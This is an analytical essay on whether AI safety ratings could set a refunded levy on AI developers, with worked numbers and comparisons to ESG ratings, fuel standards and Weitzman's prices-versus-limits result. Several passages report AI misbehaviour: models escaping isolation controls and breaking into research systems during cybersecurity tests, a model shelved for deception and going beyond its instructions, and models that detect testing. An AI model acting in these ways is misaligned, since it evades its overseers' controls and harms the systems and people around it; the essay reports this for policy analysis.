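With only five companies, even correlations this high are weak evidence that the ratings agree. Of the 120 possible rankings of five companies, 14 have a correlation of 0.7 or more with any given ranking, so a random ranking would do that well about 12% of the time. The agreement also depends on Anthropic always coming first and xAI last. FLI ranks the other three OpenAI, Google, Meta; SaferAI ranks them OpenAI, Meta, Google; and the Transparency Index ranks them Google, OpenAI, Meta.

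Small scoring decisions can change these rankings. In SaferAI's rating, Meta leads Google by one point. Doubling the weight of risk treatment, the group of criteria that covers safeguards, would put Google ahead and make SaferAI's ranking match FLI's. In the Transparency Index, 17 of the 100 items concern risks, safeguards and monitoring after release. On those alone, OpenAI scores 12, Anthropic 11, Google 6, Meta 3 and xAI 0, which moves OpenAI from third place to first.

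The FLI and SaferAI ratings are also not fully independent of each other. In its safety frameworks domain, FLI used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, although FLI's own experts did the grading.

Even raters who agree on the order can disagree about the money, because a levy depends on the distance between scores. Suppose the five developers have equal output, and each gains or pays 10 million for every percentage point above or below the group's average. With FLI's scores converted to percentages of the maximum, the results in millions are:

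| Developer | FLI | SaferAI | Transparency Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | gains 204 | gains 92 | gains 126 |
| OpenAI | gains 115 | gains 82 | gains 16 |
| Google | gains 53 | pays 48 | gains 76 |
| Meta | pays 108 | pays 38 | pays 24 |
| xAI | pays 264 | pays 88 | pays 194 |

The FLI and SaferAI ratings have a rank correlation of 0.9, but xAI would pay three times as much under FLI's rating as under SaferAI's. A regulator could shrink that difference by charging more per point under SaferAI's rating, where the scores are close together. But Google would still pay under SaferAI's rating and receive a net rebate under the other two.

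### Why a developer's place changes

Between FLI's last two editions, xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. FLI's reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had mass-produced child sexual abuse material and that people had used it to make fake nude images, including of minors. That criticism concerns xAI's conduct, but FLI had also changed its method by adding indicators for serious incidents and for military use. xAI also did not answer FLI's survey, for the first time since the first edition, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators.

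FLI keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't say how much each cause contributed, but the domain scores limit how much the new indicators could have mattered. xAI received an F for current harms, the domain that contains both new indicators. A C, the grade OpenAI and Google received, would have raised xAI's overall score by about 0.3. That would probably have put it ahead of Alibaba and Z.ai but still well behind Meta, so the new indicators alone cannot explain why Meta overtook xAI.

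Meta published a more detailed safety framework and offers rewards to people who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. It also answered the survey. But its grade rose only from D to D+. It moved up the ranking partly because xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which also had a D in the previous edition, dropped.

Results in the Transparency Index have changed more. Of the six companies it has covered every year, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. Some of this reflects what companies did. For example, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. But 55 of the index's 100 items were new in 2025 and only nine were unchanged, so much of the movement may come from changes to the index itself.

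A company's cooperation also affects its score. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and those that left it to the researchers averaged 25. To test whether the first group was simply more open, Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six items that outsiders can verify without a company's help, such as whether it has released its model's weights. The reporting companies averaged 4.6 of the six and the others 3.5, a much smaller gap. This suggests that writing the report raises a company's score by itself.

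Companies could also respond to their first scores, and their responses raised the scores by almost 10 points on average. Ten more points would put OpenAI ahead of Google and within a point of Anthropic. If money depended on the index, developers would hire people to write these responses.

SaferAI's 34% score for Anthropic is out of date because it covers a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. FLI's reviewers criticised the new version for weakening an earlier commitment to pause development. A levy that still used the old score would have rewarded Anthropic for the earlier commitment after the company had changed it.

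### What the ratings leave out

None of the three ratings measures how dangerous a developer's models are. FLI ranks Anthropic first and Mistral last, but it also describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them. Suppose a powerful model starts with 100 risk points and good safeguards remove 70% of them, while a weak model starts with 10 points and has no safeguards. The first developer deserves the better grade for its precautions, but its model still has 30 points, so it should pay three times as much under a levy on risk.

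The Transparency Index measures risk even less directly. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, for a flagship model that IBM says cost about $10 million to build. The disclosures are useful to researchers and customers, but reporting how much water a model used in training, for example, doesn't make it safer.

SaferAI comes closer because its criteria cover safeguards and the decision to stop development. But it rates what companies promise, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can score well even if its process is badly designed or it doesn't do what it wrote. For example, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the document that would normally contain them.

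No rating checks whether a developer can protect its models from theft. FLI says it cannot assess spending on this protection because companies rarely disclose it. The Transparency Index gives companies a point for describing their measures against theft, whether or not they work, and eight of 13 companies earned it.

Some newer ratings test models directly. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured how much it would cost an attacker to get four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. FLI, by contrast, gives Google three times xAI's overall score.

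That test covers only one kind of failure. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index that combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes another rating, based on how models behave as autonomous agents, in which models that anyone can download did worst. These ratings are closer to the harm than a policy document is, but they share the weaknesses of all such tests, including that some models can tell when someone is testing them.

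### Are the raters neutral?

FLI campaigns on AI policy and also rates companies on it. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 FLI statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another covers the company's position on safety laws. A developer could oppose a ban and still protect its models well. In its defence, FLI says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, left the grading to them and published the evidence they used. It also admits the experts' backgrounds shape their judgments. These are two of 37 indicators, but the indicators have no fixed weights, so nobody outside the panel knows how much these two counted.

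SaferAI helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, to write its safety framework, and then ranked G42 third of 12, ahead of Meta and Google. SaferAI discloses its role and publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of its scores, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its rank. But the framework may have scored well because people who knew the criteria helped to write it. A levy would need to bar raters from scoring frameworks they had helped to write, just as tax authorities would not let an accountant audit a return that the accountant had helped to prepare.

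The Transparency Index's team discloses its connections to AI companies. Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, which hosts open models for customers. The index gives a point for releasing a model's weights, but that point is too small to matter much.

Google's more substantial objection to the index is that some disclosures would reveal trade secrets or help attackers, for example by making it easier to poison training data. Wan and colleagues accept that there are trade-offs, but reply that companies can describe their protection against theft with little or no harm to security, and that Google and Anthropic already do. The reply is convincing on theft protection but does not address Google's worry about training data. A levy that gave rebates for every disclosure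 would reward companies even for disclosures that might make poisoning easier.

### Ratings that already move money

Investors use ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance to choose investments. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ESG ratings from six agencies. For the 924 companies that all six covered, the correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The paper attributed 56% of the disagreement to agencies measuring the same thing in different ways, 38% to their covering different things, and 6% to their using different weights.

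AI ratings appear to agree better, but a figure based on five companies is hardly comparable with one based on 924. The causes of disagreement may also differ. The three AI raters mostly cover different things: FLI grades a mixture of conduct, policies and test results, SaferAI grades promises, and the Stanford team counts disclosures. A common set of weights could settle close rankings, such as Meta against Google, but a regulator would still have to decide which of these things to pay for.

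Berg and colleagues also found that an agency with a good opinion of a company tends to rate it well in every category. This could affect FLI's panel, whose members may grade the same company in several domains. Anthropic came first or joint first in five of the six domains, which may be because it is better in most of them or because graders' good opinion of it raised its grades across domains.

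Credit ratings from the largest agencies agree far more closely than AI safety ratings do, with correlations above 0.9. Credit agencies can check their ratings against defaults, which happen often enough to show whether borrowers with low ratings are riskier, but safety raters have no comparable record of AI disasters to check against.

Ratings that agree closely can still be inaccurate. Since the 1970s, borrowers have usually paid the credit rating agencies that rate them, and could switch to a more generous one. After the 2008 financial crisis, an official US inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

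AI developers do not pay for the three ratings in the same way, but money already affects some of the evidence. FLI reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay the outside testers who examine their models, which limits the testers' independence. If a levy made a good result worth 100 million, a tester known to be strict might lose customers. The regulator could prevent this by assigning testers to developers and paying the testers from the levy.

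### Which parts could support a payment?

Individual facts are a better basis for rebates than overall scores. An official can check whether a company published its risk evaluations when it released a model, which only four of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index did. The official can just as easily check whether the company names its outside testers. If the official makes a mistake, the company can appeal against a specific finding. The payments should be small, because publishing a document costs little and is weak evidence of how safe a model is.

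Developers could earn money for their promises once an auditor has confirmed that they kept them. California can already fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework. Stelling and colleagues observe that detailed commitments can create legal liability, which gives companies a reason to write that they "may consider" a pause instead of promising one. Paying for kept promises would give them a reason to make firm ones. The payment should apply only to promises on a list drawn up by the regulator, because developers would otherwise promise what they already do.

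FAR.AI's method could eventually support larger sums, because it tests models under identical conditions and gives the result in dollars. The regulator would have to keep its attacks secret and change them often, since developers could otherwise block the known attacks and leave their models open to similar ones. The four models tested are too few to show how much the results would change if a different team ran the test.

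FLI's overall grade could not be the basis for a payment. A company that owed 264 million would have a right to know which indicators had cost it the money, and FLI's method does not produce that information. Companies would also dispute the grade boundaries. FLI's table gives OpenAI a C for its score of 2.28, but the text of the same report gives it a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

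The existential safety domain is the part of FLI's index least suited to setting rebates. In it, experts judge companies' plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, and no company scored above a D+. The low grades may be justified, but nobody has yet shown which plan would work, so a rebate based on them would reward developers for agreeing with the panel. Protection against theft is more suitable because hired attackers can test it, but the regulator would have to hire them itself.

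## Is it enough to be safer than the others?

Even if risk scores were perfectly accurate, a levy with full refunds would pay developers for being safer than average, however dangerous the average was. Suppose three developers have equal output and the charge is 10 million per risk point. Over a year, each releases a more powerful model and its risk score doubles.

| Developer | Score before | Net result | Score after | Net result |
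| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | gains 200 million | 40 | gains 400 million |
| B | 40 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| C | 60 | pays 200 million | 120 | pays 400 million |

Developer A now receives 400 million for a model as risky as the one for which B received nothing a year earlier. B now poses twice the danger it did then and still pays nothing. A plain tax would have collected 1.2 billion in the first year and 2.4 billion in the second, while the levy collects nothing on balance in either year.

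Doubling its risk did cost B money, though. If B had kept its old model while the others doubled their scores, the average would have been about 67 and B would have received 267 million. If B alone had doubled its score, it would have paid 267 million. In both cases, doubling costs B two-thirds of the full charge on the added risk, because B gets a third of its own payment back. Some safeguards also become more valuable. One that removes a quarter of B's risk saves it 67 million at a score of 40 and 133 million at 80.

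The levy therefore still discourages each developer from adding risk, but the charge may be too low. If each point does 30 million of harm, B's extra 40 points cost the public 1.2 billion, yet B will release the model if the model earns more than 267 million in extra profit. A plain tax at the same rate would also be too low, but it would at least make AI more expensive as it became more dangerous.

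### Safer use, but more of it

Total harm also depends on how much people use the models. If the average risk per unit of use falls from 50 to 40 while use grows from 100 to 150 units, total risk rises from 5,000 to 6,000. Sweden's boilers halved their emissions per unit of energy between 1992 and 2007, but their total emissions stayed about the same, partly because the scheme came to cover more plants.

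A refund based on output can add to this growth. *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?* (Holland, Hughes and Knittel, 2009) shows how this happens under rules like California's, which limit the average carbon emissions per unit of energy in fuel. Such a rule works like a feebate that taxes fuels above the standard and subsidizes fuels below it.

Suppose that petrol emits 10 per unit of energy and ethanol emits 6, and that a company must bring its average down to 9. These numbers are invented.

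| | Petrol sold | Ethanol sold | Average emissions | Total emissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the standard | 100 | 20 | 9.3 | 1,120 |
| Company sells less petrol | 60 | 20 | 9 | 720 |
| Company sells much more ethanol | 96 | 32 | 9 | 1,152 |

Both responses meet the standard, but the second raises total emissions by 3%. The lenient standard makes such an increase more likely because ethanol is 3 below it and petrol only 1 above, so the subsidy for a unit of ethanol is three times the tax on a unit of petrol. With a standard of 7, the tax would be three times the subsidy.

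In simulations of the American fuel market, Holland and colleagues found that the standard was unlikely to raise total emissions. In one case, a 10% cut in emissions per unit of energy reduced the total by 45%. The more certain drawback was the cost of $307 to $2,272 per ton avoided. The standard gives people no reason to drive less, which would be one of the surest ways to cut emissions. A rule that divided current emissions by a company's *past* energy production would achieve the same reduction for $60 to $868 per ton, because selling more ethanol would no longer help a company comply.

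An AI levy could copy this by sharing the refund according to past output, so that extra use would not increase a developer's refund. But companies would expand early if they knew which years would count, and a company that had planned to close anyway would receive a windfall. Fixed shares would also soon be out of date in AI, and new developers would get no refund. Updating the shares every year would restore much of the subsidy for output.

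The same problem can arise in schools. Holland and colleagues cite research on South Africa, where pass rates in school-leaving exams rose after 1997 although slightly fewer pupils passed. According to the research, this was partly because of how schools responded to pressure to raise their pass rates. An AI developer could similarly lower its average risk score by giving away a harmless model alongside its dangerous one. If the harmless model scored 0, the dangerous one scored 60, and each had 100 units of use, the developer's average would fall from 60 to 30. Its total risk would be unchanged, but its refund would be larger.

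### Use, capability or the weakest developer

Growth in a model's use is worthwhile as long as each extra use brings more benefit than harm. If more people ask a model for medical advice, for example, its bad advice does more harm, but its good advice also does more good. The refund can push safer developers to grow past the point where the benefit outweighs the harm, because it cancels the charge for the harm that their models still do.

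Other harms depend more on what a model can do than on how many people use it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident during the company's internal cybersecurity tests. Models running with reduced safeguards escaped their isolation controls and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A levy that multiplied risk scores by customer use would have charged nothing for these tests, so it would have to cover models inside the company too.

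When attackers can choose among models, the weakest developer matters most. Suppose the three developers' scores change from 20, 40 and 60 to 10, 20 and 75. The average falls from 40 to 35, but attackers can now use a more dangerous model. Developer C would pay 400 million instead of 200 million, which might eventually persuade it to improve, but attackers could use its model in the meantime.

### When a limit is better than a charge

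Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper that economists still use to compare taxes with limits, considers a government that is unsure what compliance will cost. A charge then leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, and a limit leaves the cost uncertain. The approximate result is:

advantage of the charge = σ² × (*c* − *b*) / (2 × *c*²)

Here σ is the typical error in the government's estimate of what the next cut costs, *c* is how quickly that cost rises as firms cut more, and *b* is how quickly the benefit of the next cut falls. The charge is better than the limit if *c* is larger than *b*, and worse if *b* is larger.

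Suppose each further AI risk point costs 0.5 million more to remove than the last, and the regulator's estimate is typically wrong by 2 million.

| Fall in benefit with each further point removed | Better choice |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 million | Charge, by 3.2 million |
| 0.5 million | No difference |
| 2 million | Limit, by 12 million |

With these costs, the charge can outperform the limit by at most 4 million, but the limit's advantage grows without bound as the benefit changes more sharply. Weitzman likewise concludes that charges can be disastrous far more often than limits can.

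One of his examples is a river that becomes unfit for swimming above a certain level of pollution. Going slightly over that level does great harm, while staying slightly further below it brings little benefit. AI may have similar thresholds. A model that can almost break into a well-protected network is much less useful to an attacker than one that can.

Two other points in the paper favour limits for AI. A charge works better when many firms have unrelated costs, because the firms that can cut most cheaply then cut the most. Frontier developers are few and use similar methods, so a safeguard that is unexpectedly expensive for one will probably be expensive for the others. It can also be easier to check whether a firm has met a limit than to measure the harm it does. The pollution that seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine is hard to measure, but an inspector can see whether the mine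 has installed the required equipment.

But a limit loses much of this advantage if the regulator doesn't know where the threshold is. Suppose a disaster costing 40 billion will happen once a model's score passes some point between 40 and 80, with every point equally likely. Each extra point in that range then adds 1 billion in expected harm. Because expected harm rises steadily, a charge could work well in theory, but it would have to be 1 billion per point, 100 times the rate in the examples above, and few companies could pay it. A government may also care more about avoiding a disaster than its expected cost suggests, so a cautious limit is still the better choice for the worst risks.

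### Making payments follow the total

A levy can respond to absolute risk if the government changes the refund. The table returns to the three developers whose scores doubled.

| Scheme | Developer B pays, before → after (million) | All three pay, before → after (million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full refund | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Fixed pivot of 40 points | 0 → 400 | 0 → 1,200 |
| 60% refund | 160 → 320 | 480 → 960 |
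| Plain tax | 400 → 800 | 1,200 → 2,400 |

The fixed pivot makes the industry pay for the whole increase above 40 points. But it also makes the treasury pay if scores fall far enough, which cost France and New Zealand a lot of money. If scores fell to 10, 20 and 30 instead, the treasury would owe the developers 600 million.

A cap on the refund would avoid that deficit. The regulator could return all the money while the average score was 40 or less, and hold the refund per unit of output at the level for 40 if the average rose higher. After the scores doubled, the government would keep 1.2 billion, which it could spend on independent safety research. Developers would also have a stronger incentive to reduce risk. Adding to their own risk would no longer increase their refund, so they would face the full charge of 10 million per point instead of two-thirds of it. The main difficulty is that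 a harder test could raise every score and trigger the cap by mistake, so the regulator would have to adjust the cap whenever the test changed.

A partial refund, like the 60% that Sweden's environment agency proposed, doesn't require anyone to choose a line, and total payments rise and fall with total risk. But even an average developer pays from the start, so the levy would win less support. With a 60% refund, developer A's gain in the first year falls from 200 million to 40 million.

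None of these changes sets a maximum. A developer with a profitable enough model could pay any of these bills and release it.

### The limits that developers and governments use

Some developers already set absolute limits for themselves. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even for models it does not plan to release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching the threshold did not stop the release, but it meant the model needed stronger safeguards.

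The framework also has an exception that depends on competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI can adjust its requirements in such cases only if the overall level of risk does not increase. The exception makes some sense for misuse, since an attacker who already has one dangerous model may gain little from another, but less for accidents, because each new model could cause an accident of its own.

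OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the framework. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. Even so, OpenAI has scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

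A levy alone might not have led to the same decision. Suppose a developer with 30% of the industry's output can keep a model that scores 45 or replace it with one that scores 60. At 10 million per point, the new model would cost it 105 million more a year under a fully refunded levy. If it expected the new model to bring in 500 million in extra profit, it would release it. If the industry average was 70, the developer would receive a rebate even with the new model.

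Governments set duties that don't depend on how other developers perform. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers decide in advance how much risk they would accept, so companies still set much of the actual limit themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies the European rules. Unlike the company's own Preparedness Framework, it relies on legal thresholds for computing power.

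Newer proposals would place limits earlier in development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledges that matching those industries' rigour will be hard.

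In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company's leaders want AI labs to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. In a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is partly fair, because the limits would "evolve" and someone would still have to decide which safeguards were sufficient. But if an outside body judged the evidence, a requirement to show that safeguards work before going further could stop a developer.

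### A levy beneath the limits

Sweden charges for emissions on top of each plant's legal limit, and most plants came to emit considerably less than the limit allowed.

An AI regulator could likewise ban the release of any model that scored above 60 and apply the levy to the rest. In the example where every score doubled, developer A could release its model with a score of 40, but B and C would have to reduce their scores from 80 and 120 to 60. A would gain 133 million, while B and C would each pay 67 million. B or C would save 6.7 million for each further point it removed, so both would still have a reason to go below the limit.

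The three scores would total 160, compared with 120 before the new models and 240 without the limit. A limit on each model therefore slows the increase in total risk but does not prevent it, especially if use is growing. A cap on the refund would make the industry pay for the rest of the increase. A collective limit like Norway's would be a poor substitute for individual limits, because improvements by the other developers could keep the industry within the limit even if one model were very dangerous.

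A company that exceeded the limit would have to withdraw the model or pause its training, and could also lose its refund. The government would have to leave out OpenAI's exception for models that resemble a rival's, because otherwise one careless release could weaken the limit for every company.

The limit should depend on dangerous abilities as well as safeguards, since METR found that the low risk from Anthropic's models was due mainly to their limited abilities. Checks would have to begin during training, because a developer's own tests can cause harm before release.

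Measurement errors matter more under a limit than under a charge. Suppose a test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model with a true score of 65 would pass a limit of 60 about 16% of the time, and a model with a true score of 55 would fail just as often. Lowering the limit to 50 would reduce the more dangerous model's chance of passing to about 0.1%, but the safer one would fail 84% of the time. Under the levy, such errors matter less because they tend to cancel out over the years.

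The regulator could therefore reserve limits for dangers that a test can show fairly clearly, such as hired attackers stealing a model or a model breaking into a protected network unaided. The levy could cover smaller differences between models that pass those tests.
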